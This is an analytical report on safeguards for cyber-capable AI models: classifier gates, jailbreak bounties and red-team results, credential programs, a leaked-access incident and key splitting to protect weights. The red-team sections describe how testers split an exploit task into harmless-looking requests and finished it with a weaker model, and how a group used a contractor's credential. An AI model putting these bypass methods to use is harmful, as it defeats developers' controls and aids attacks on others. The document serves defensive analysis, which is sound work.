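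A separate cyber model reduces the exposure only if the public model is worse at the locked task. If the developer makes the cyber model by training a general model to refuse less, the general model keeps nearly all of the ability, and a single classifier miss can still expose it to users. OpenAI evidently considers its general models capable enough to need a gate, since it requires Red approval before reducing refusals on Astra, one of its GPT-6 models.

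Developers can test whether the second model adds protection by running both models on the locked task with their safeguards turned off. If the two score about the same, the second model adds no protection when a classifier misses a request. If the public model scores much lower, the separation has a second layer that no jailbreak can remove. A large gap is most likely when the ability comes from specialized training that the developer can leave out, such as training on biological data. It is less likely for exploits, because the skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

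### Attempts to break the gate

Anthropic has published more test results for its gate than for most safeguards of this kind. The tests have mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with a model broadly as if it had no safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, but no universal one. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

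The UK's AISI got further, making progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial period of testing, although it did not complete one. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they use one at scale.

Three companies tested Fable 5.1 before its release in September. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 24 code files with known flaws. It got Fable to identify the flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate them, which the rules allow, but it got no working exploits. Gray Swan also tried to extract information with 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones.

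The most informative test came from Trajectory Labs, which made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one of these was permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four of the ten, they ended up with a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the parts that turned Fable's material into an attack.

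Anthropic plays this down because the weaker model did the critical work and because Anthropic expects such models to do about as well unaided. A tester could check that prediction by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable's help. If that model failed, Fable's help would have mattered, even though no single answer broke the rules.

The result also exposes a general problem with classifiers. They assess one conversation at a time, and an attacker can spread a project over several conversations, accounts or companies' models. Keeping logs for 30 days helps with the first two but not the third, because no developer sees the requests that go to its rivals.

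Anthropic is developing a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 regardless of the other factors. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale follows the same reasoning as the three-cost formula, since a bypass is worth little once the capability is easy to get elsewhere.

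### What a failed search shows

A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak sounds like strong evidence, but a simple calculation shows how limited it is. Suppose that testers have the same small chance of finding one in every hour they work, and that finding one takes m hours on average. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then

P = e^(−T/m)

This falls to 5% when m is about a third of T. After a thousand failed hours, we can therefore be 95% confident that the average search time is at least about 330 hours. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, finding a bypass would cost more than roughly $50,000 on average. A casual misuser would not spend this much, but an organized criminal group might. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours, for which the same calculation gives a minimum average of only about 25 hours.

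Even these figures hold only if the attacker is no better than the testers. Bounty hunters vary in skill, and many try similar tricks, so a thousand hours of their work may achieve much less than a thousand hours of work by an expert team. AISI made partial progress in a short time, which suggests that experts would need less time. Attackers can also automate the search and share what they find. However, a real attacker risks having Anthropic close their accounts, which testers usually don't.

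A failed search is also evidence only about the system the testers attacked. Anthropic has retrained the model and its classifiers since the June bounty. In September it repeated its automated test on both versions, with some new tasks and eight runs per model, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. This test is more useful than the bounty for judging 5.1 because it compares the two versions under the same conditions. However, Anthropic designed and ran it, and most of the test's tasks in June were much simpler than real attacks.

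A successful search is easier to interpret than a failed one. One working universal jailbreak proves that the gate can fail, and the time testers took to find it gives a rough estimate of the effort required. So a developer should ask testers to record their hours and report partial progress, and should keep paying them after launch. In July, Anthropic opened a permanent program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable.

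### Stolen weights and distillation

Stolen weights come without the classifiers, and since Fable and Mythos have the same weights, stealing the public model means stealing the restricted one.

Offering the model to everyone may also make theft easier. A restricted model for a few dozen partners needs relatively few machines. Fable serves the general public, including customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so readable copies of the same weights presumably exist in many more places. A developer that offers the public a gated version of a dangerous model should therefore improve its protection against theft at the same time, even though the public never receives the weights.

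A rival can distill a model without bypassing the gate, by training its own model on the answers the gate permits. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. The figures do not measure how much the developers' models improved.

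Fable's classifiers try to recognize distillation and send those requests to the fallback, so that the rival at least learns from a weaker model. Distillation is harder to recognize than a request for an exploit, because each question may be harmless on its own and the evidence is in the pattern across thousands of accounts. The developer can look for accounts that share payment details or send similar prompts, and can make fraudulent accounts more expensive to create.

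A working gate will keep finished exploits out of the rival's training data, but it will not keep out the programming skill in Fable's ordinary answers or the search for flaws in source code, which version 5.1 opened to everyone. Both help a rival build a model that can later learn to write exploits, which makes the capability easier to get elsewhere even if no one breaks the gate.

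## Issuing, limiting and revoking credentials

An attacker who can't get past a model's classifiers may be able to use a vetted account instead. They could lie on an application, steal a key or find an approved user willing to share access. The cheapest of these methods determines K, the cost of obtaining a credential, so a trusted access program has to make all of them expensive.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programs for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October 2026. OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red, whose launch The Stack covered in August. The table lists the main rules in force in early December.

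| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Number of users | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys that expire within seven days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Phishing-resistant sign-in, no API keys, company-controlled devices, background checks |
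| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, testing fixes | Organizations and individuals | Each organization chooses its users | A hardware security key for individuals |
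| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Each organization chooses its users | Stronger verification; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |

Defense Access and Daybreak Blue cover similar work but limit it differently. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that Anthropic adjusts to the tier. Blue reduces refusals on older models such as GPT-6 Sol, but according to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Someone who steals a Blue account therefore gets fewer refusals only from older models, but the same limit applies to honest defenders.

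### Proving identity and need

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A criminal who has only a scan of someone else's passport should fail the identity check, but the check can't show what a person with a real passport intends to do. Identity checks mainly make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they give investigators a real person to look for.

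OpenAI makes individuals secure their accounts before it checks their identity. This order is sensible because a newly approved user might otherwise have only a password protecting the account. Applicants must also be at least 18.

Proof of need is harder to judge. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged flaw. A smaller firm that has no such item must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

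The one-year rule stops a gang from applying with a newly registered company, but not with one it registered at least a year earlier. A skilled criminal could also earn a credit by reporting a real flaw. A reviewer can still reject a suspicious firm that meets the listed requirements. Even so, these rules probably raise K by less for a well-funded group than for a lone criminal, because a group with money and patience can obtain most of the evidence.

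A company's in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. This confirmation addresses consent, which a classifier can't check, but it covers tests that haven't happened yet, so it is a promise to get consent rather than evidence that anyone gave it.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is currently delaying Red Team reviews. Two days leaves little time to investigate an applicant. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which is fair to an honest applicant who forgot a document but also lets a dishonest one learn by trial and error what gets approved.

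Both companies restrict what approved users can pass on. OpenAI bans the use of Daybreak for customers or in products that customers use. Anthropic approves each outside service separately. If a security firm uses Claude to work for a client, the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Without such restrictions, one vetted company could resell access to people whom nobody has vetted.

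### Tying the credential to a device or program

A password or API key is a string of characters, so a copy works as well as the original. Phishers exploit this by tricking someone into typing a password into a fake sign-in page.

A hardware security key prevents phishing with a secret number that never leaves the device. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge. The key uses the secret number to sign the challenge together with the website's address, and the website checks the signature. A fake page has a different address, so the real site rejects any signature the fake page collects. OpenAI calls physical keys one of the strongest defenses against phishing.

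Individual Daybreak users have needed such a key since October 1, a month later than the deadline the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, had reported. OpenAI requires a passkey that the user cannot copy or back up to another device, and it doesn't accept passkeys on phones or in password managers. It uses attestation to check the model of each new key. A thief would normally have to steal the physical key to use the account from elsewhere. But malware on a computer where the user has already signed in may not need the key, and a user can still share access deliberately.

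Attackers also target account recovery. Someone who controls a user's email can often reset the passwords of the user's other accounts, so OpenAI's rules disable email recovery, text-message codes and password sign-in. A user who loses every sign-in method must use a recovery key saved in advance and then wait 48 hours. The wait gives the real owner some time to notice an attempted takeover. But a user who also loses the recovery keys may never get the account back.

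Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out the cost to organizations of buying keys, shipping them to users and replacing lost ones. The research firm also expects difficulties with emergency access and with automated software pipelines, where a program may scan code overnight with nobody there to touch the key.

For programs, Anthropic recommends workload identity federation. The customer's cloud provider issues a signed statement identifying the running program, which the program exchanges for a temporary credential. Customers therefore don't have to store permanent API keys, which can be left in code repositories by accident. From December 15, even Defense Access will no longer allow permanent keys and will require phishing-resistant sign-in. Anthropic's rules for the upper tiers are inconsistent. The application requirements call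 for new API keys at least every seven days, while the setup instructions require administrators to turn API keys off. The setup rule probably matters more in practice, because a workspace (a separate area of a customer's account) stays inactive until it meets the setup requirements.

The upper tiers also require several protections on the customer's side. Company email accounts make it easier to remove people who leave. Company-controlled devices reduce the chance that someone uses the model from an infected home computer, and background checks address the risk from insiders. Limits on outgoing network traffic make it harder for a program using the model to reach systems outside the authorized test. But the application only asks organizations to attest that they have these protections. A rule that Anthropic's servers enforce is more reliable because it still applies when a customer is careless.

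### What a cap on users achieves

An attacker needs only one leak. If each of n users has the same independent chance p of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Neither company publishes a leak rate, so suppose p is 1%. With 25 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%, and with 75 users it is about 53%. Better protection for each user can have the same effect as a shorter list. If the 75 users each had a 0.33% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would also be about 22%.

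However, Anthropic's caps apply to each organization, not to the whole program. Twenty organizations with 25 users each would have 500 users, and if each user had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. So the caps can't keep the program free of leaks, but they keep each group small enough for someone to know everyone in it, and they leave fewer suspects after a leak.

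Anthropic also lets an organization add only members of the team it named in its application, and counts every administrator toward the limit. If the organization goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. This gives managers a reason to keep the list up to date.

The formula overestimates the risk if each person in a small, well-run team has much less than a 1% chance of leaking access. It also assumes that leaks are independent, which they often aren't. An attacker who takes over a company's sign-in system could get all 75 accounts at once.

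Short-lived keys limit how long each leak lasts, without changing how often leaks happen. Suppose every leak is a stolen API key, and that nobody notices a stolen permanent key for 90 days. With 75 users and a 1% annual leak rate per user, the organization can expect 0.75 leaks a year, or about 68 days of unauthorized use. If keys expire after seven days, a key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average, which reduces the expected unauthorized use to less than three days a year. A key that someone left in old code will probably have expired before anyone finds it.

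These numbers overstate the benefit if the thief works fast, because three days is a long time for an automated system that can write exploits around the clock. Expiry also does little against malware that stays on the user's computer and copies each new key, or against an insider who receives new keys as part of the job.

### Monitoring, and the Mythos Preview incident

Vetted users face fewer blocks, so the developer relies more on detecting misuse afterward. Anthropic requires data retention by default for everyone in its program, but organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal use. OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval.

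Customers have good reason to dislike retention, because a security team's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in its own products, and a thief who stole the logs would learn where to attack. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible customers will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not yet generally available in early December.

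The best-known failure of a restricted release happened before most of these rules existed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group used that person's access and worked out the model's online location from information in an earlier leak. The group supported its claims with screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

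Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR noted soon afterward that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

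The reports suggest a failure of authorization. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, knowing where a model is shouldn't help anyone who lacks permission to use it, but the group apparently got in by guessing the location and using a contractor's genuine credential. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* also blames the reliance on vendor environments instead of technical controls. Monitoring also seems to have failed, since the group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch.

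The current rule that keys expire after seven days would have done little to prevent this leak, because a contractor who still has the job can get a new key every week. Requiring company-controlled devices and approved network addresses would have made it much harder for forum members elsewhere to connect. But these rules apply to customers, and this leak came through a supplier. A developer has to hold its own contractors to at least the same standard and give each of them access only to the models they are working on.

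### Revocation and OpenAI's verification error

A developer can quickly revoke access to a hosted model by changing its own records. At OpenAI, a change to an API project takes effect within about 15 minutes.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. An individual user can also lose OpenAI's Daybreak approval by turning off the required account security or removing the last qualifying hardware key. The user then has to restore the account's security and repeat the identity check, and reapproval is not guaranteed. This rule is sensible because a thief could otherwise weaken an approved account's security and keep its permissions.

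A revocation can also result from the developer's own mistake. In August 2026, individual users reported that they had suddenly lost access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI wrote on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It added, "This was our error." OpenAI invited them to reapply under its current eligibility rules but did not promise approval.

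Reapplying made matters worse for some users. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described losing access without warning after more than a month. Support told the user to apply again, but the new check found them ineligible, and support then said it could not restore the earlier result. Two others in the thread described similar problems, and one of them dated the loss to August 19. Another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, concerns a user who lost access in July because a paid plan had lapsed. The user subscribed again but got stuck on a page asking them to retry.

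OpenAI did not explain in its notice what went wrong. The wording suggests that the faulty process had approved some accounts without a proper check. If so, OpenAI was right to recheck them, and some of the people complaining may never have qualified. A few forum posts are not enough to show whether this happened or how many users were affected.

A developer in this position can cut everyone off immediately or let them continue while it rechecks them. For exploit development, an immediate cutoff seems right, because one criminal could do serious harm in a week. For defensive work like Blue's, a warning and a short deadline would usually be better, since a security team may be relying on the model during an attack.

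Appeals are also difficult to design. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This frustrates honest users, but if support staff could grant access, an attacker would only need to deceive one of them. It would be safer to have a small, separate team reexamine the original evidence and correct mistakes, with a second person approving each change.

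### Government approval of users

In June 2026, the US government began helping to decide who could use new models. President Trump signed an executive order that created a process, described as voluntary, for reviewing the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The government also barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline.

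Some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access after the cutoff, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that even parts of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency with its own cybersecurity specialists, lost access to Mythos 5.

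On June 26, OpenAI said that at first only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 20 customers had approval, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The group included more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*. Fable 5 stayed offline for the time being.

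OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." DW reported that the government had not said how it would vet organizations or on what grounds it would grant them access.

The government's role after June is disputed. In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now dictating who could use new models. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that this meant the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC report, a White House official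 denied that it approves private companies' releases, but this doesn't directly address the claim that it decides who can use the models.

In August, leading developers agreed to a new voluntary framework for government review. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Smaller AI developers were unhappy about this. A company that can't see the framework can't prepare for its threshold or contest being left off the list of partners.

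The government's role in Anthropic's current program is narrower and more openly disclosed. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the government, and says so in its public rules. It also says that most companies running critical infrastructure don't need this tier.

The best reason to involve a government is that it may know things a developer can't find out. Anthropic can confirm that a company exists and employs certified testers, but an intelligence agency may know that the company is a front for another state. Such knowledge is useful for vetting the few dozen people who might test attacks on a power grid. It is a much weaker reason to let officials choose the ordinary customers of a general-purpose model, because delays there affect far more people and political favoritism is a greater danger. In either case, the government could publish its criteria without revealing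 intelligence about particular applicants.

### A long list or a short one

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) makes a case for wide access. It refers to the company's plan for "democratizing AI-powered defense" and says the program is meant to help every layer of the defensive ecosystem. Glasswing's slow progress with volunteer projects, which many large companies depend on, supports part of this argument. A program for only the largest companies leaves out some of the defenders who most need help. Those it turns away may settle for weaker open-weight models that no developer monitors.

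David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, made the opposite argument after the Mythos Preview incident. Anthropic had chosen about 40 companies, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. "It was bound to happen," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez, adding that each new member of the group made a leak more likely. Under the leak formula, a group of 1,000 users, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking, has less than a one in 20,000 chance of going a year without a leak.

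The incident shows that a group with help from a contractor could get in. It isn't good evidence for Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have breached the model, because a state would still have had to find its own way in, and nobody has published evidence that one did.

How long the list should be depends on what an attacker would gain from a leaked account. Cheap models can already do much of the analysis needed to check a reported flaw, so one more leaked account helps an attacker little, and excluding honest defenders does more harm. Difficult exploits are still much harder to get elsewhere, which justifies a shorter list and slower checks. Both companies roughly follow this pattern, admitting individuals to the defensive tiers and reserving the offensive tiers for organizations.

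Skilled testers who work alone fare worst under this approach. Anthropic lets independent researchers and bug bounty hunters apply only for Defense Access. OpenAI says a few individuals may have Red access as an exception, but no individual can apply for it. An organization can offer safeguards that a lone tester usually can't, such as managed devices and colleagues who might notice misuse. A developer could supply some of these itself, for example by letting a vetted individual use the model only on a monitored computer that the developer controls. That would cost more per user than a company account, but the developer would be judging independent testers on their work instead of on whether they have an employer.

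## Splitting the key that decrypts the weights

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, describes an April incident that matches the Mythos Preview leak. Contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody got the weights. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

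Anthropic expects theft of weights to become more tempting because stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation make it harder to extract a model's abilities in other ways. Encrypting the weights stops thieves who lack the key, but not employees who have it. The developer can split the key so that no single employee can decrypt the weights.

### From the weight file to the custodians

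The developer generates a random number, the data key, and encrypts the weight file with it. It then encrypts the data key with another random number, the master key, and stores the result next to the file. Encrypting one key with another is called wrapping. Finally, the developer splits the master key into shares, gives each share to a different custodian and destroys the original. In a threshold scheme, any t of the n custodians, called a quorum, can use the key together, and fewer than t cannot.

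To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to a protected device, and a quorum of custodians enter their shares. The device rebuilds the master key, unwraps the data key and erases the master key. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the weights into its memory.

Wrapping keeps the shares small. In the usual schemes, each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model directly among five custodians would produce five terabytes of shares. A share of a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. Wrapping also makes the master key easy to replace, since the developer only has to rewrap a few data keys. Replacing the master key doesn't help if someone has already copied a data key, because the copied key will still decrypt every old copy of that file.

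The main drawback of a quorum is the time it takes to gather. A large service starts servers at all hours, and nobody can gather three executives each time. The custodians can instead approve a standing rule, such as letting a certain group of servers unwrap the data key for a week. They then meet only for rare events, such as moving the model to a new data center. But during that week, anyone who controls one of the servers can decrypt the weights without the custodians.

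### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 ordinary padlocks and 252 keys per scientist, but Shamir's solution gives each scientist a single number instead.

It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. For a threshold of two, the developer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and gives each custodian a different point on the line. For a higher threshold, the developer uses a curve that takes t points to determine:

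f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret. The developer picks the other coefficients at random, and custodian number i receives f(i). "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of custodians.

Suppose the secret is 11, any two of three custodians should be able to recover it, and p is 17. The developer picks 5 as the random coefficient:

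f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

Custodian 1 gets 16. Custodian 2 gets 4, the remainder of 21, and custodian 3 gets 9, the remainder of 26.

If custodians 1 and 3 combine their shares, they find that the value changes by 9 − 16 = −7 over two steps. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so each step adds 5. Going back one step from custodian 1's share gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11.

From a single share, custodian 1 can work out only that the secret plus the coefficient is 16, modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the coefficient would be 16, and if it were 3, the coefficient would be 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one coefficient, and the developer chose the coefficient at random, so all 17 remain equally likely no matter how much computing power custodian 1 has. Shamir shows that the same is true of any t − 1 shares, for any threshold t. A real key needs a much larger prime, but the steps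 are the same.

The proof assumes everyone reports their shares honestly. If custodian 3 hears custodian 1's share and then announces 10 instead of 9, custodian 1 will calculate a secret of 2, while custodian 3, who knows both true shares, can calculate 11. Verifiable secret sharing, which the cryptographer Benny Chor and three colleagues introduced in 1985, adds information that lets custodians detect false shares. A device that accepts shares without displaying them also prevents this trick, although a false share can still make recovery fail.

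### Why half a key is a bad share

Cutting a 128-bit key in half and giving 64 bits to each of two custodians makes the key much easier for either of them to guess. Each custodian has to guess only the other half, which has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. If 10,000 chips could each test a billion keys a second, they would try all of those values in about three weeks, but they would need about a billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

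Giving each custodian a share as long as the key avoids the problem. The developer generates a random 128-bit string for one custodian and gives the other the XOR of that string and the key. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If a four-bit key were 1011 and the random string 0110, the other share would be 1101. Combining the shares by XOR restores the key, but either share alone leaves all 2^128 keys possible.

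XOR sharing is simpler than Shamir's scheme, but it needs every share. If either custodian loses theirs, the key is gone.

The payment-card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, requires both split knowledge and dual control when staff handle readable keys by hand. Split knowledge means that each person's part reveals nothing about the whole key, and dual control means that at least two people must act together. Key-management guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, similarly requires that fewer shares than are needed to rebuild the key reveal nothing about it except possibly its length, which rules out cutting the key in half.

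A developer can have dual control without split knowledge. If the whole key is written on a sheet of paper in a safe with two locks, two people have to open the safe, but either of them can then memorize or photograph the key. Careless storage can also expose a properly split key, for instance if both custodians back up their shares to the same computer.

### How many custodians, and how independent

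Suppose five custodians each have an independent 5% chance of compromise in a year, whether through theft, bribery or malware. A thief needs three shares of a 3-of-5 key. The chance of getting them is

P = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five custodians are compromised. If a single custodian held the whole key, the chance of compromise would be 5%, about 43 times as high.

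The developer also has to consider lost shares. The table assumes that each share has a separate 5% chance of being lost.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that too few remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Shamir recommends the middle row, n = 2t − 1, for robust storage. The custodians can lose t − 1 shares and still recover the key, and a thief who gets t − 1 of the remaining shares learns nothing about the key.

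While a model is still running, 4-of-5 may be a better choice than the middle row. A lost master key is usually repairable then, because the developer can encrypt a readable copy with a new key, but stolen weights can't be recovered. If the only copy is in an archive, though, losing the key means losing everything the developer spent on training.

Custodians also have to be reachable. If each is unavailable 20% of the time, a 4-of-5 quorum will be impossible to gather about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for 3-of-5. A developer that expects emergencies would probably do better to add custodians than to lower the threshold.

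All these figures hold only if each custodian's risk of compromise is independent of the others'. If one administrator manages all five custodians' computers and has a 5% chance of compromise, the risk goes back to at least 5%. Even a 1% chance that one software flaw exposes every share raises the risk for the 3-of-5 key from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Using different equipment, employers and locations for the custodians would therefore help more than adding two people from the same office.

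The risk also grows the longer the shares stay the same. If nobody changes them for five years, a thief can collect one in the first year, another in the third and the last in the fifth, and the chance of getting three rises to about 8%. Shamir proposed replacing the shares regularly without changing the secret. In the small example, the developer could switch to f(x) = 11 + 2x, which gives new shares of 13, 15 and 0. A thief who combined custodian 1's old share with custodian 3's new one would get 7 instead of 11. Yearly replacement would reduce the five-year risk to about 0.6%, provided that the custodians destroy their old shares so that the thief has to start again each year.

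The US National Security Agency used a related idea in the STU-II secure telephone. The user carried a plug-in device containing part of the secret, and the telephone gave the device a new sequence every time the user reinserted it. A copy a spy made overnight would stop working as soon as the user plugged in the original. If the spy used the copy first, the original would fail in the morning and reveal the theft. If the theft of key shares would produce no such warning, the developer should replace the shares on a schedule.

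### Where the key is whole again

Shamir illustrated threshold schemes with a company whose checks needed three executives' approval. Each executive had a magnetic card with one share of the company's signature key. A signing device read three cards, rebuilt the key and later destroyed it. Shamir reasoned that the device needed no protection against inspection because it contained no secret. That is true between uses, but the device has the whole key while signing, so someone who had tampered with it beforehand could save a copy.

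Threshold cryptography can avoid rebuilding the key. Each custodian's computer performs part of the calculation with its own share, and another computer combines the results. In the small example, suppose that unwrapping requires multiplying the secret by 3. Custodian 1 multiplies 16 by 3 and gets 14 modulo 17, while custodian 3 multiplies 9 by 3 and gets 10. The line through these two results crosses the axis at 16, which equals 3 times the secret modulo 17. The computers get this result without calculating the secret itself, 11.

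This version is useless for security, because anyone who sees a result can divide it by 3 to get the share. Real systems replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse with a practical amount of computation. The custodians can also generate their shares jointly, so that the whole master key never exists, even at the start.

Another option is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. Many of these modules can require a quorum of smart cards before they perform a sensitive operation. A thief who breaks into the developer's network can't simply copy the master key out of the module. But if the thief takes over a server that has permission to use the module, the module will unwrap data keys for the thief. The developer should therefore protect the module physically and also limit and log requests to it.

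The wrapping must also be strong. RSA, a common method for wrapping keys, fails if an attacker can factor a very large number. NIST has long advised against 1024-bit RSA keys, and the factoring records of September 2026 give developers another reason to use much longer ones.

Neither threshold cryptography nor a hardware module protects the weights once they are decrypted, and the server has to hold them in readable form for as long as it answers requests. Splitting the master key therefore raises K, the cost of obtaining a key, but does not change B, the cost of a bypass, if the attacker can copy the weights from a running machine.

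AI companies often run their models on other companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the company's safety policy, argues that model weights are at most as secure as the companies that provide the computers. It concludes that Anthropic probably could not withstand corporate espionage by those providers. The general argument is convincing, since splitting the key among Anthropic's employees would not stop a cloud provider's engineer who can read a server's memory. Whether any provider's engineers can do that depends on its internal controls, which outsiders rarely see.

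Isolating the servers limits where readable weights can go. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments to find out how much extreme security practices would slow its staff, and had explored what running without outside network connections would require. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It now plans to run some of its inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", but most of the prototype work did not cover comparable physical security.

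### Two-person approval at the laboratories

AI labs have published more about approvals than about keys. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement of its approach, recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access must give a coworker a business reason, and the coworker grants access for a limited time.

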